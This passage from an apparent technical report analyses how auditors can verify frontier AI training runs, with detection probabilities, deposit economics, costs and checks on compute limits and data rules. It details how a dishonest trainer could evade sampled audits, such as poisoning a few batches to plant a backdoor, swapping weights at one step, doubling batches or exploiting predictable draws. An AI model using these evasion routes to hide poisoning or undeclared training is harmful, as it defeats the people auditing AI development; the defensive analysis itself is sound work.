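Nguyen and colleagues compared the rule with real audits of partly fabricated runs. Under the rule, if ten segments per run are replayed, at most 35% of runs should pass when a tenth of the run is fabricated, 3% when three-tenths is, and 0.1% when half is. Across three types of model, the measured pass rates were 31–49%, 2–4% and 0% respectively. The 49% came from 22 passes in 45 runs, and in 21 of those 22 none of the replayed segments was fabricated, so the high rate was mostly due to chance.

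The auditor has to choose f, the smallest fraction of false entries it wants sampling to catch. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use 1%, which they call a tuning choice. They describe security below that level as "not a hard theorem", because it relies on the network tap and the other commitments to catch false entries that sampling misses. Nobody has worked out how small a fraction could still help a cheater.

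### Steps, layers and entries

In practice the auditor samples at three levels: steps within the run, layers within a step, and entries within the result of an operation. Let f<sub>s</sub>, f<sub>l</sub> and f<sub>e</sub> be the false fractions at these levels, and k<sub>s</sub>, k<sub>l</sub> and k<sub>e</sub> the numbers of draws. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list every way a false record could pass and add up the probabilities:

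| How a false record could pass | Upper limit on the probability |
|---|---|
| The trainer opens a commitment to values other than the original ones | number of steps × chance of breaking one commitment |
| The auditor checks a false step but none of its false layers | k<sub>s</sub> × (1 − f<sub>l</sub>)<sup>k<sub>l</sub></sup> |
| The auditor checks a false operation but none of its false entries | k<sub>s</sub> × k<sub>l</sub> × (operations per layer) × (1 − f<sub>e</sub>)<sup>k<sub>e</sub></sup> |
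| The auditor checks no false step at all | (1 − f<sub>s</sub>)<sup>k<sub>s</sub></sup> |
| The proof system accepts a false proof | (1 + k<sub>s</sub>) × chance for one proof |
| The trainer predicts the audit seed, or the auditor opens a different seed from the committed one | chance of breaking the seed's commitment |
| The choices derived from the seed are not random enough, or the trainer forges the auditor's signature | chance of breaking either |

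The extra 1 in the fifth row is for the initial proof. The first row and the last three depend on breaking cryptography, which should be extremely unlikely.

The entry term is also tiny for matrix products. Each layer of Llama 3.1 405B has seven products in the forward pass, and each needs two more in the backward pass, which makes 21 per layer and 2,646 per step. If the auditor checks every product in 1,000 steps, and a false product has at least 1% false entries, the term is about 1,000 × 2,646 × 10<sup>−20</sup>, or 3 × 10<sup>−14</sup>.

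The chance that the auditor checks no false step is much larger. If 1% of all steps are false and the auditor checks 1,000, this chance is 0.99<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 4.3 × 10<sup>−5</sup>. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give this as the dominant term. But it assumes that the auditor checks every layer of all 1,000 steps. They estimate that proving one full step would take 1,024 GPUs 7 hours, even with an unrealistically small batch, so proving 1,000 steps would take about 290 days.

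The sum can also greatly overstate the risk. The paper allows for checking only 500 entries of attention's output, and 500 draws miss a 1% deviation about 0.7% of the time. Multiplied by 126 layers and 1,000 steps, this gives an upper limit of more than 800, which is useless for a probability. The calculation adds up the chances of a miss in every checked step, although a cheater has to escape in all of them. A better estimate multiplies the fractions first:

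miss probability = (1 − f<sub>s</sub> × c × d)<sup>k</sup>

Here c is the chance that a challenge to a false step covers a false operation, and d is the chance that the entry check then detects it. For a full-step challenge, c is 1. If attention is false in one layer of each false step, d is 0.993 and the miss probability for 1,000 challenges is 4.6 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, barely higher than before.

The number of steps an auditor must check grows quickly as deviations become rarer. Checking 1,000 of 100,000 steps gives about a 10% chance of finding at least one false step if there are 10, and a 1% chance if there is only one. To have a 99% chance of finding a single false step, the auditor would have to check 99,000 steps.

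### Ten thousand shallow checks and ten deep ones

For a run of 100,000 steps, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest making 10,000 challenges to single operations, 500 to single layers, 100 to chains of six layers and 10 to full steps. They choose this mix to cover different kinds of threat and do not derive it from a target miss probability.

The table below shows how the mix performs against three deviations. It assumes that each single-operation challenge picks one of the 2,646 matrix products at random, and that any challenge covering a false product detects it. One-layer and six-layer challenges cover either the forward or the backward pass, and the six-layer chains are fixed groups of layers.

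| Deviation | 10,000 single operations | 500 layers | 100 six-layer chains | 10 full steps | Whole mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of steps, with every product false | almost 100% | 99.3% | 63% | 10% | almost 100% |
| 1% of steps, with one product false in each | 4% | 2% | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| One step, with every product false | 10% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 10% |

In the first case, any challenge to a false step will expose it, so detection depends on how many different steps are challenged, not on how deep the challenges go. The 10,000 shallow challenges alone would have a probability of about 10<sup>−44</sup> of missing the deviation.

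Shallow challenges are much less likely to succeed in the second case. Each one must land on a false step, a 1 in 100 chance, and then on the false product within it, a 1 in 2,646 chance. The combined chance is about 1 in 265,000, so 10,000 shallow challenges have about a 4% chance of catching the deviation. The ten full-step challenges are more than twice as likely to catch it, because each needs only to land on a false step. By the paper's estimates, they take 70 hours of proving on 1,024 GPUs, compared with at most 56 hours for all the shallow ones. Catching this deviation with 99% probability would require 459 full-step challenges or about 1.2 million single-operation ones.

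The mix also includes too many entries per product. Checking 4,605 entries reduces the chance of missing a false product to 10<sup>−20</sup>, which helps little when the auditor has a 96% chance of never picking that product. Checking 459 entries would still catch a 1% deviation 99% of the time. The auditor could then check ten products in each of the 10,000 steps for about the same proving time, raising the chance of catching the second deviation from 4% to 31%. The results in the other two cases would be about the same as before, but the trainer would have to rerun more of each challenged step.

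Exact replay checks every product in a step, which makes this choice unnecessary. Replaying 1,000 of the 100,000 steps would catch either of the first two deviations with 99.996% probability. It takes about 1% as much computing as the run itself, not counting any steps replayed between a checkpoint and the challenged step.

Neither breadth nor depth helps much in the third case, because the auditor first has to pick the one false step. Even the 10% in the table can overstate the chance of detection, because a trainer that swaps in another model's weights between two steps can leave every matrix product correct and falsify only the update. None of the 10,000 challenges to matrix products would expose the swap, and the ten full-step challenges would have a 0.01% chance of exposing it.

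To catch a single false step reliably, the auditor needs to check every step, even if each check is small. One such check, described earlier, tests whether a few random weights moved further than the optimizer allows, and it would work against a sudden swap. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mention a more thorough option, in which each step's proof also verifies the previous step's proof, so that one short proof at the end covers the whole run. This would remove the step-sampling term from the sum, but not the entry-sampling term. At 7 hours per step, proving the whole run would keep 1,024 GPUs busy for about 80 years.

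### How little harmful data is enough

Rare deviations matter because a trainer may need very few of them to change a model's behavior. In the system built by Liu and Sharma, each update has an independent 1% chance of a check, so r altered updates escape with probability 0.99<sup>r</sup>:

| Altered updates | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 250 | 92% |
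| 500 | 99.3% |

In tests, the measured detection rates matched this kind of calculation almost exactly. The calculation assumes that checking an altered update always reveals the change. No attack in the tests altered 1% of the weights without changing their compressed form, but if an attacker could do so, the guaranteed chance of catching 250 altered updates would fall from 92% to about 2.5%.

Experiments on data poisoning suggest how many altered updates a cheater might need. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data to plant a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but not with 100. For the largest model,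 the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

If the trainer put each of the 250 documents in a different batch, checking 1% of the batches would catch the trainer 92% of the time. But the documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so all 250 would fit into less than 3% of a single 15.6-million-token batch. If one poisoned update were enough, the same check would catch the trainer only 1% of the time.

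It is unclear whether one poisoned update would be enough. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training a public model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They trained for 100 steps, with poisoned text making up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch. The attack needed more poisoned samples in total when each poisoned batch contained more of them. They suspect that the model has to take several gradient steps on the poison. A trainer that spread poison over all 100 steps would face a 63% chance of detection. If it poisoned every fifth batch, the sparsest schedule they tried, it would alter only 20 updates and face an 18% chance.

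A dishonest trainer also has more freedom than the attackers in these experiments, who could only add text. It can choose the exact batch, change the learning rate or write new weights directly. A trainer would therefore probably need fewer poisoned steps than an outsider does.

More recent work found backdoors that survive later, clean training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained on data that was 0.1% poisoned, then taught to operate a computer's command line from clean examples. For 93% of test requests containing the trigger, the finished model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries. Some effect remained at a poison rate of 0.0005%, and larger models were more vulnerable than smaller ones. Poison scattered at random at the 0.1% rate would be easy to catch, because a 15.6-million-token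 batch would contain about 15,600 poisoned tokens and nearly every step would be false. A sampled audit is more likely to miss small amounts of poison packed into a few steps.

A proof that samples entries could easily miss a single substituted document, though an exact replay of the step would reveal it. If the trainer uses an undeclared document but computes everything afterward correctly, the only false entries are at the input, where the recorded values don't match the declared text. A document of 1,680 tokens makes up about 0.01% of the batch, so a random sample of 4,605 input entries would include at least one of its tokens only 39% of the time. An auditor worried about the training data should check the input at every token position. Each token requires two Merkle paths, one to the dataset and one to the recorded values, so the full check would take about 47 seconds on 1,024 GPUs at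 the paper's rates.

### Scheduling the draws

All these probabilities assume that the trainer can't tell which steps are safe to falsify. It can work this out if the auditor fixes the total number of checks and reveals each one as the run proceeds. Nguyen and colleagues found this weakness in their own design, which draws ten segments per run and announces them after each pass through the data. Once the trainer has seen all ten, it knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. On average, the last of ten random draws falls 91% of the way through a run, which leaves the final 9% unprotected. Even with 500 draws in a run of 100,000 steps, about 200 steps would on average follow the last draw, and a trainer needs only one step to swap in new weights.

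Nguyen and colleagues propose giving each segment an independent chance of being checked, as Liu and Sharma do for each update, so that earlier draws can't be used to predict later ones. The total number of checks then varies a little. At a 1% rate over 100,000 steps, it is about 1,000, and usually between 940 and 1,060. Keeping the seed secret until the run ends also solves the problem, but it requires the extra storage described earlier.

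Auditing in windows can work slightly better than drawing steps independently. Suppose the auditor divides the run into windows of 100 steps, secretly picks one step from each, and reveals its choice after the window closes. The auditor still checks 1% of steps on average. If the trainer falsifies one step in each of 100 windows, the auditor has a 63% chance of catching it, the same as with independent draws. If the trainer falsifies all 100 steps of one window, the auditor is certain to catch it. Concentrating the same number of false steps in fewer windows only raises the chance of detection, so this schedule is never worse for the auditor than independent draws.

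The auditor might also concentrate on suspicious or especially important steps. Clean training slowly weakened the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, so a cheater has a reason to act late in the run. With 1,000 checks, the auditor could double the rate from 1% to 2% in the last tenth of the run, but the rate in the first nine-tenths would fall to about 0.9%. Adding checks to a uniform random sample is safer, because the sample's guarantee still holds if the auditor's suspicions are wrong. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues likewise treat adaptive weighting as an addition that needs extra assumptions.

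Restarts need a strict rule too. A trainer that altered 250 updates passes a 1% check about 8% of the time, but if it could abandon failed attempts and retry, it would have a 57% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The risk is greater when the auditor announces each draw immediately, because the trainer might go back to a recent checkpoint instead of repeating the whole run. Liu and Sharma therefore allow one registered attempt per run and count an aborted attempt as a rejection.

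### Deposits and penalties

An auditor doesn't need to catch every cheater if the penalty for being caught is large enough. In OVIG, the system for outsourced fine-tuning, the penalty comes out of the trainer's deposit, and Su and colleagues work out how large it has to be. Let

- R be the payment for the job
- L be the amount the trainer loses from its deposit if it fails
- S be the training cost it saves by cheating
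- V be any other benefit it gets from cheating successfully
- p be the probability that the audit catches the cheating
- e be the probability that the audit rejects an honest trainer

If honest training costs C, an honest trainer earns on average (1 − e)R − C − eL. A cheater earns (1 − p)(R + V) − (C − S) − pL. Honesty pays better when

(p − e)(R + L) > S + (1 − p)V

Suppose a contractor receives $1.2 million for a fine-tuning job that costs it $1 million. The run has 500 intervals, the auditor replays 25, and e is 0.5%, which Su and colleagues suggest as a cautious assumption. If the contractor skips a tenth of the intervals, it saves $100,000, but the audit catches it with probability 1 − 0.9<sup>25</sup>, or about 93%. The left side of the condition is then about $1.1 million even with no deposit, so the risk of losing the payment is enough to deter the contractor from cheating.

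Now suppose a competitor of the customer offers the contractor $1 million to plant a backdoor by falsifying one interval. The contractor saves nothing on training, and the chance of detection is only 25/500, or 5%. The condition becomes

0.045 × ($1.2 million + L) > 0.95 × $1 million

so L has to exceed $19.9 million, more than sixteen times the payment. Such a deposit also hurts honest contractors. With a 0.5% chance of wrongly losing it, an honest contractor's expected profit falls from $200,000 to about $94,000.

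No deposit is large enough if p is no greater than e, because an honest trainer then fails at least as often as a cheater. At the worst false-rejection rate in OVIG's tests, an honest trainer would fail this audit about 24% of the time, well above the 5% chance of catching the backdoor. The auditor therefore needs accurate checks before imposing penalties.

Deposits suit paid contractors because a contractor mostly wants to save money, and to save much it must skip enough work to make many intervals false. The customer can also estimate the savings, hold the deposit and withhold payment. Su and colleagues assume that all parties try to maximize their expected payoff, which is reasonable in a commercial market.

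A state that trains a forbidden model for military advantage may value it far more than any deposit it would agree to hand over. The expected penalty is uncertain because other states may disagree about the evidence or be unwilling to impose sanctions. Exposure might still deter a government that cares about its reputation or fears a matching response from its rivals, but nobody can reliably estimate V or L.

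For regulated companies, fines can replace the deposit, but they also have to be large enough to make up for a low chance of detection. If an audit has a 1% chance of finding a single false step, a $1 billion fine deters only cheating worth less than about $10 million to the company.

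## What verification costs and what assurance it buys

An audit adds five expenses. Training runs more slowly because every step has to be repeatable, and the trainer uses computing and storage to record the run. Generating proofs takes GPU time, and the auditor needs some computing to check them. Network taps must also be bought.

The trainer does most of the work. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the trainer must produce the proofs because they use its secret weights and data, though a law or contract could make the auditor pay for the GPU time. The auditor does much less computing. Xia and colleagues needed 47 seconds to check a proof of one fine-tuning step, a seventh of the time it took to produce, and the newer Peigné-Lefebvre design aims to check proofs in milliseconds.

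### The budget for a $100 million run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the cost of auditing a $100 million training run with 100,000 steps for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, assuming that a GPU costs $2 an hour.

| Item | Who bears it | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower, deterministic training | Trainer | $1.6–8.2 million | Slowdown measured on a 7-billion-parameter model and eight GPUs, then extrapolated |
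| Hashing during training | Trainer | $0.5–1.5 million | Estimated |
| Storing 81 terabytes of weights | Trainer | $50,000 a year | Estimated |
| Initial proof on a small batch | Trainer, unless the auditor pays | $1,000 | Estimated |
| Mixed challenges | Trainer, unless the auditor pays | $326,000 | Estimated |
| Checking the proofs | Auditor | Almost nothing | Estimated |
| Network taps | Auditor | No price given | Design target only |

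With one year of storage, the priced items add up to $2.5–10.1 million, which the paper rounds to 2–10% of the training cost. A slowdown of 1.6–8.2% would also add between one and five and a half days to a 67-day training run, and this delay might matter more than the expense to a developer racing its competitors.

The $326,000 pays for challenges at four depths. The paper estimates each price by dividing the expected number of constraints in the proof by an assumed proving speed to get the GPU time, then multiplying that time by the hourly price.

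| Challenge depth | Price of one | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | $12 | 10,000 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | $60 | 500 | $30,000 |
| A chain of six layers | $360 | 100 | $36,000 |
| Full step | $14,000 | 10 | $140,000 |

On these figures, the trainer spends $2.2–9.8 million to make the run checkable before any challenges are made, about 7 to 30 times the cost of the challenges themselves. Doubling the number of challenges would raise the total cost by only 3–13%, so an auditor who makes very few wastes most of what the trainer has already spent.

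It also means that engineers can save more by speeding up deterministic training than by trimming the audit. Reducing the slowdown by one percentage point would save $1 million, enough to pay for the whole mix three times. A developer that already trains deterministically for other reasons would save even more. But extra challenges are cheap only if they are shallow. At $14,000 each, 500 full-step challenges would cost $7 million, about as much as making the run checkable.

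### Costs missing from the budget

The $12 for a single-operation challenge covers only the proof. The trainer must first rerun the step far enough to rebuild the challenged tensor and its Merkle tree, which on average means repeating about half the step. A whole step costs about $530 in GPU time at the same hourly price, so the reruns for 10,000 challenges would cost roughly $2.5 million, nearly eight times the proving budget.

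The auditor could reduce the cost to about $500,000 by making ten single-operation challenges in each of 1,000 steps. It would still be almost certain to notice if 1% of the steps were completely false, but its chance of catching a single completely false step would fall from about 10% to 1%.

Storage could cost more too. The $50,000 covers only the weights from the last 100 steps, and adding the optimizer state raises it to about $250,000. If the auditor waits until the run is over and the trainer keeps a full checkpoint every 20 steps, storage at the same rate costs about $12.5 million a year. Challenges to 10,000 scattered steps would also force the trainer to repeat more than half the run to reach those steps from its checkpoints. Auditing in windows during training avoids both problems, as long as the trainer keeps the full state for every step in a window until that window's challenges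 are over.

A larger problem is that the proving prices assume a batch of only 2,048 tokens, and checking weight gradients takes much longer with a realistic batch. If a third of the single-operation challenges fall on weight gradients, and half of the layer and six-layer challenges cover the backward pass, the mix would cost about $56 million at 15.6 million tokens per step. A run the size of Llama 3.1 405B with only 100,000 steps would use ten times as many tokens per step, raising the cost to about $560 million. Challenges to the forward pass would still cost roughly their listed prices. The low total for the mix therefore depends on finding a way to check only samples of what goes into each weight gradient.

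The taps could also be expensive. If each of 16,384 GPUs had its own network link and a tap for each link cost $500, the taps would cost about $8 million. The $500 price is illustrative because nobody sells such a tap. The auditor could reuse the taps for later runs.

### Three levels of assurance

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give prices for three audits of very different strength. All the prices are estimates, and they all assume the small batch.

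| Audit | Estimated cost | What it should catch | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute limit only | $15,000–25,000 | A much larger model, dataset or number of steps than declared | Changes that leave the amount of computing the same |
| Mixed challenges | $326,000 | Errors throughout 1% or more of the steps | A few false operations, or a swap of weights at one step |
| 500–1,000 full steps | $7–14 million | Errors of any kind in 1% or more of the steps, if they affect enough entries | False work confined to a few steps |

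An audit of the compute limit consists of the initial proof, about ten challenges to the input data and a count of the steps from the network tap. The initial proof accounts for nearly all the cost, at a full price of $14,000, while ten single-operation challenges cost $120. Looking for excess computing costs little because it leaves traces throughout the run. Ten random checks would find undeclared data 99.9% of the time if a trainer used twice as much data as it declared, but only 61% of the time if it used 10% more than it declared.

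This audit would almost certainly miss forbidden examples that the trainer substituted for declared ones in a few batches. It also wouldn't detect starting weights from an earlier, undeclared run unless the auditor checked them separately. It is adequate for checking compliance with a rule about the size of a run, but it provides little evidence about what the model learned.

The mixed challenges also test whether the trainer followed its procedure, but they are reliable only against widespread deviations. Paying for 500 full-step challenges greatly improves the chance of catching a trainer that makes small changes in many steps. Spending another $7 million would raise the chance of catching a single false step by only half a percentage point, and near-certain detection would cost about $1.4 billion. Time also limits the number of challenges, since proving 500 to 1,000 of them would occupy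 all 16,384 of the trainer's GPUs for about 9 to 18 days.

Exact replay looks far cheaper for this purpose. Replaying 1,000 complete steps costs about $530,000 in GPU time, or $1.6 million if three separate systems each do the replay, as Cankaya proposes. These estimates assume a realistic batch size but exclude the cost of the sealed facility.

### How far the estimates could move

The GPU time needed for a proof depends on how many constraints each multiplication and addition needs, and how many constraints a GPU can prove per second. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume 90 constraints, within a range of 50 to 150, and a speed of one million constraints per second, which they warn may be optimistic. The table shows how the estimates for the small batch would change with different values.

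| Assumption | Compute limit only | Mixed challenges | 500–1,000 full steps | Whole budget with the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 constraints, stated speed | $15,000–25,000 | $326,000 | $7–14 million | $2.5–10.1 million |
| 50 constraints | $8,000–14,000 | $181,000 | $4–8 million | $2.3–9.9 million |
| 150 constraints | $25,000–42,000 | $543,000 | $12–23 million | $2.7–10.3 million |
| Proving ten times slower | $150,000–250,000 | $3.3 million | $70–140 million | $5.4–13.0 million |
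| 150 constraints and ten times slower | $250,000–417,000 | $5.4 million | $117–233 million | $7.6–15.2 million |

The number of constraints hardly affects the total budget, because the slowdown in training costs far more than the mix. If proving were ten times slower, the mix would still be affordable for a $100 million run, but 1,000 full-step challenges would cost more than the training itself.

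A speed estimate for a system that nobody has built could plausibly be off by a factor of ten. Xia and colleagues tested a public version of zkLLM, which proves inference, and their timings imply that proving a pass through a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 25 minutes. Its developers had reported about 13 minutes for a model almost twice that size. This comparison is rough because the software and hardware were not identical. Another prover, tested under conditions closer to the original ones, reached 89% of its published speed.

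The benefit of further engineering is also hard to predict. Xia and colleagues made four changes to zkLLM meant to speed it up, but the median proving time only fell from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds because losses in some places offset gains in others. In another system they review, engineers made one part of the prover almost eight times faster, but this made the whole proof only 1.27 to 1.64 times faster. Memory can be a harder limit than speed. A proof of one fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-parameter model used 56 gigabytes of GPU memory, which exceeds the capacity of the smaller of the two GPU types in their tests.

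Proving could also become 10 to 100 times cheaper if someone made Freivalds' shortcut work with rounded numbers.

### Measured systems at their own scales

Three working systems have published overheads, all for much smaller jobs than a frontier run.

| System | Job behind the figure | Added cost | Who does most of the extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Witnesses, by Liu and Sharma | Training a 2-billion-parameter model on two GPUs, with 1% of updates rerun | Up to 19% more time and 11% more GPU memory (measured) | Trainer |
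| OVIG, by Su and colleagues | Fine-tuning 24.9 million weights of a 4-billion-parameter model, with 5% of the run replayed | 14.3% more computing (from measurements, modeled for a million steps) | Committee of five auditors |
| SciCheck, by Nguyen and colleagues | Training models with 100,000 to 500,000 weights, with ten segments replayed | 1.5–2.3 times one retraining (measured) | Auditor |

The percentages measure different things. The 19% is how much longer training takes, while the 14.3% compares all the computing, including the auditors' replays, with an unverified run. SciCheck's figure covers only the auditor's work. Measured the same way as OVIG's, it would be an overhead of at least 150–230%. OVIG's figure also leaves out calibration. None of the three systems faces the communication problems of a cluster with thousands of chips.

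Training Witnesses, OVIG and SciCheck provide different kinds of assurance. Training Witnesses relies on a disguised program, and OVIG relies on an honest majority of auditors. If a trainer tampered with a single segment, SciCheck would catch it only 1.5–12% of the time. None of the three offers the secrecy that makes zero-knowledge proofs so computationally demanding.

The overhead of an extra check is easier to compare. In Training Witnesses, rerunning 1% of the updates should add only about 1% to the computing, so most of the overhead probably comes from recording every update. The auditor adds little, because it can check the record as it arrives using one processor core and a fixed amount of memory.

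SciCheck also requires the auditor to do its own training run, which takes a lot of compute, but further checks add almost none. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that replaying 29 segments would take 1–4 seconds and catch at least 95% of runs in which a tenth of the work is fabricated.

In OVIG, the overhead depends largely on how much of the run the committee audits. It is 3.1% for a 1% audit, 14.3% for 5%, and 28.4% for 10%. Auditing less requires a larger deposit to discourage cheating. For the job in the table, Su and colleagues calculate a deposit of about $2,436 for a 1% audit, $493 for 5%, and $256 for 10%.

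The length of each replayed interval matters even more. Auditing 5% of a run in intervals of 2,000 steps raises the total computing to 1.143 times that of an unverified run. Auditing 5% as scattered single steps raises it to about 16.5 times, because the auditors repeatedly have to load checkpoints and verify hashes. A large run would have different loading overhead, but the size of this increase is a good reason to measure that overhead before planning thousands of scattered challenges.

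### Time to deployment

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated in June 2026 that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, or until mid-2029. They contrast this with six to ten years for custom verification chips, which engineers would have to specify, test, manufacture, certify and install throughout clusters. The comparison favors their own design, since a proof of concept is not yet a system that regulators can use everywhere. Their design should still save years by avoiding a new type of AI chip, because its network taps could use programmable chips already on the market.

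The 36 months depend mainly on solving three problems:

- making the backward pass through attention deterministic with less than 5% overhead
- matching the bytes on the network to the tensors that the trainer recorded
- proving a complete backward pass in the arithmetic that GPUs use

Faster attention and a reliable network format are engineering problems with clear tests of success. The proof of the backward pass is riskier. The estimate also assumes that specialists in cryptography, hardware and machine learning work on these and ten other open problems in parallel.

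Even if they succeed on time, the system would cover only part of frontier training. Extending it to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, requires proof that the right weights were selected. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the cost per step to depend on the number of active weights rather than the model's total size, but they have not calculated prices for such models.

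Work has continued since June. Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026) describes a funded position for one of the design's three authors, at about $8,000 a month for 4 to 12 months. The researcher will work mainly on theory, starting with limits on the computing used in pretraining, while another team builds prototypes and runs experiments. In November, Xia and colleagues still treated the June design as a research agenda and knew of no published system in which network hardware commits to tensors as they pass through.

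On Manifund, the researcher says the most likely failure is that no protocol turns out to be both secure and affordable. The project could then map the tradeoff between cost and security or prove that some combinations are impossible, and better software might still bring the costs down. Given this risk, the 36 months is for now a research target, and regulators should not yet rely on it as a delivery date.

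## Checking compute limits and data rules

A rule on AI training usually concerns only one or two properties of a run, such as the total compute or the content of the data. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the trainer can add its limits to the commitment it publishes before the run. It might declare the maximum number of operations and steps, the type of training, and the hash of a program that screens the data. The trainer can make these limits public while keeping the specification private.

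### A running total in every proof

Each step proof then carries a running total of the computing used so far:

total after step t = total after step t − 1 + cost of step t

The proof is valid only if the new total is within the declared limit. Suppose the limit is 1,000 operations and the batch grows after the second step:

| Step | Cost of the step | Running total | Can the trainer prove the step? |
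|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | Yes |
| 2 | 200 | 400 | Yes |
| 3 | 300 | 700 | Yes |
| 4 | 300 | 1,000 | Yes |
| 5 | 300 | 1,300 | No |

The trainer can still run step 5, but it can't produce a valid proof of it. The checking program calculates the number of operations in each step from the specification. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B needs about 3.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations for a batch of 15.6 million tokens, so a trainer that declared the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations as its limit could prove only about 264,000 steps. The addition and comparison take fewer than 100 constraints per step, which is negligible.

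In a sampled audit, however, most steps never get a proof, so the total carried into a challenged step comes from an unchecked step. The trainer could fix this by giving every step a tiny extra proof that covers only the counter. If every step uses the same amount of compute, the program could instead multiply that amount by the step number, which the hash chain already records.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues make the running total of operations public, which could reveal the size of the model. Anyone who learned that a batch used 3.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations on 15.6 million tokens could divide the operations by the number of tokens, then by six operations per token per weight, and get about 405 billion weights. A safer version would keep the total private and prove only that it was below the limit.

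The rule also has to define which operations count. To save memory, many trainers discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. This raises the number of operations per weight per token from about six to about eight, so two trainers could honestly report totals for the same run that differ by a third.

### Four ways to exceed a compute limit

The running total counts only the work in the specification, and the chips may have done more. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe four ways a trainer could hide extra computing so that it appears to stay below a legal threshold.

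The trainer could train a wider model than it declared, with larger tables of weights. The Merkle tree over the starting weights would then have the wrong shape. Suppose the trainer declares a table with three columns but uses one with four, and numbers the weights row by row. The first weight of the second row should be the fourth item in the tree, but it is the fifth. When the initial proof opens the fourth item, it gets a weight from the first row instead and fails.

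A more careful cheater would commit to a real narrow model and train the wide one alongside it. The initial proof would pass, so the auditor would have to rely on the network tap. Doubling a model's width roughly quadruples its weights, so machines that share weights and gradients would send about four times as much data.

The trainer could also use more layers than it declared. If it declares 100 layers and trains 126, then in the record, the output of layer 100 goes straight to the final operation that predicts the next token. The real predictions came from layer 126, so they don't follow from the recorded values. The gradient entering layer 100 doesn't follow from them either, because it has passed backward through the 26 undeclared layers. A single challenge at either point would reveal the mismatch, and the tap would record extra traffic between machines.

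A third option is to train on more data than the committed dataset contains. The auditor can open random inputs from the record and check that they match the committed order of the data. If the trainer used α times as much data as it declared, only 1/α of the steps used declared examples. The chance that Q random openings all land on such steps is (1/α)<sup>Q</sup>, so the auditor detects the extra data with probability

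1 − α<sup>−Q</sup>

| Data used, compared with the declared amount | Steps with declared data | Openings needed | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10% | 2 | 99% |
| 2 times | 50% | 7 | 99.2% |
| 1.1 times | 91% | 49 | 99.1% |

The formula assumes that undeclared examples fill whole steps and appear in the record. A trainer could instead double every batch and record only the declared half. Every opened input would then be correct. The tap might not reveal the extra examples either, because in fully sharded data parallelism the size of the weights and gradients doesn't depend on the batch size.

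Checking the weight gradients would reveal this trick, since they would include contributions from examples missing from the record. But one such check would cost about $3,700 with 15.6 million tokens per batch, and ten would exceed the $15,000–25,000 budget for auditing a compute limit. The auditor could also check the time between links in the hash chain, because a doubled batch takes about twice as long.

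Finally, the trainer could run more steps than it declared. The machines exchange gradients at every step, so the tap can count the steps and compare the count with the number of links in the chain. If the chain has 100,000 links and the tap counted 130,000 steps, the trainer has to explain the extra 30,000. Steps repeated after hardware faults may account for some of them, if the trainer logged the repeats at the time.

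Checking a compute limit takes less work than checking the full training procedure because a trainer can't exceed the limit by much in only a few steps. To exceed its declared computing by 10% in a run of 100,000 steps, it must do the equivalent of 10,000 extra steps, so a small random sample is likely to find some of the excess. A backdoor, by contrast, might need only a handful of altered steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues still use the larger audit as their default, partly because a formal analysis might reveal ways around these four checks. The doubled batch suggests that this caution is justified.

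### Rules about the data

A data rule might allow at most 1% of the training texts to contain code for exploiting security flaws. The check uses a random sample of texts from the committed dataset, determined by the audit seed. For each sampled text, the trainer proves that it is in the Merkle tree and that a public classifier (a program that labels texts) gave it a particular label. The auditor learns only the share of sampled texts that the classifier flagged.

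Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to turn this into a statement about the whole dataset. If the auditor samples n texts, the chance that the flagged share in the sample is at least ε below the true share is at most

e<sup>−2nε²</sup>

Suppose the classifier flags 0.5% of the sample and the limit is 1%, so ε is 0.005. The auditor needs about 92,000 texts to be 99% confident that the dataset obeys the rule.

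Existing proof systems might be adequate for this. The classifier's answers don't have to match anything the training GPUs calculated, so the proof can use integer instead of floating-point arithmetic. Liang and colleagues' prover took 41 seconds to cover the main operations of a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 512 tokens. At that speed, 92,000 texts of that length would take about 44 days one after another, and the trainer could divide them among many machines.

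Hoeffding's inequality requires a much larger sample than necessary when the prohibited content is rare. Showing with 99% confidence that less than 0.01% of texts break a rule takes 230 million texts, even if the classifier flags none of them. If a fraction f of texts break the rule, the exact probability that k random texts include none of them is (1 − f)<sup>k</sup>. Using this formula gives the same confidence after about 46,000 clean texts.

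A sample of this size cannot enforce a complete ban. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant their backdoors. If a dataset of 15.6 trillion tokens contained 250 such documents among 9.3 billion of similar length, a sample of 92,000 would have about a 1 in 400 chance of including any of them. Scanning the whole dataset would be better, and this could be done in a sealed facility without a zero-knowledge proof. A classifier with 100 million weights would need about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations to read it, less than 0.01% of the computing used for the training run.

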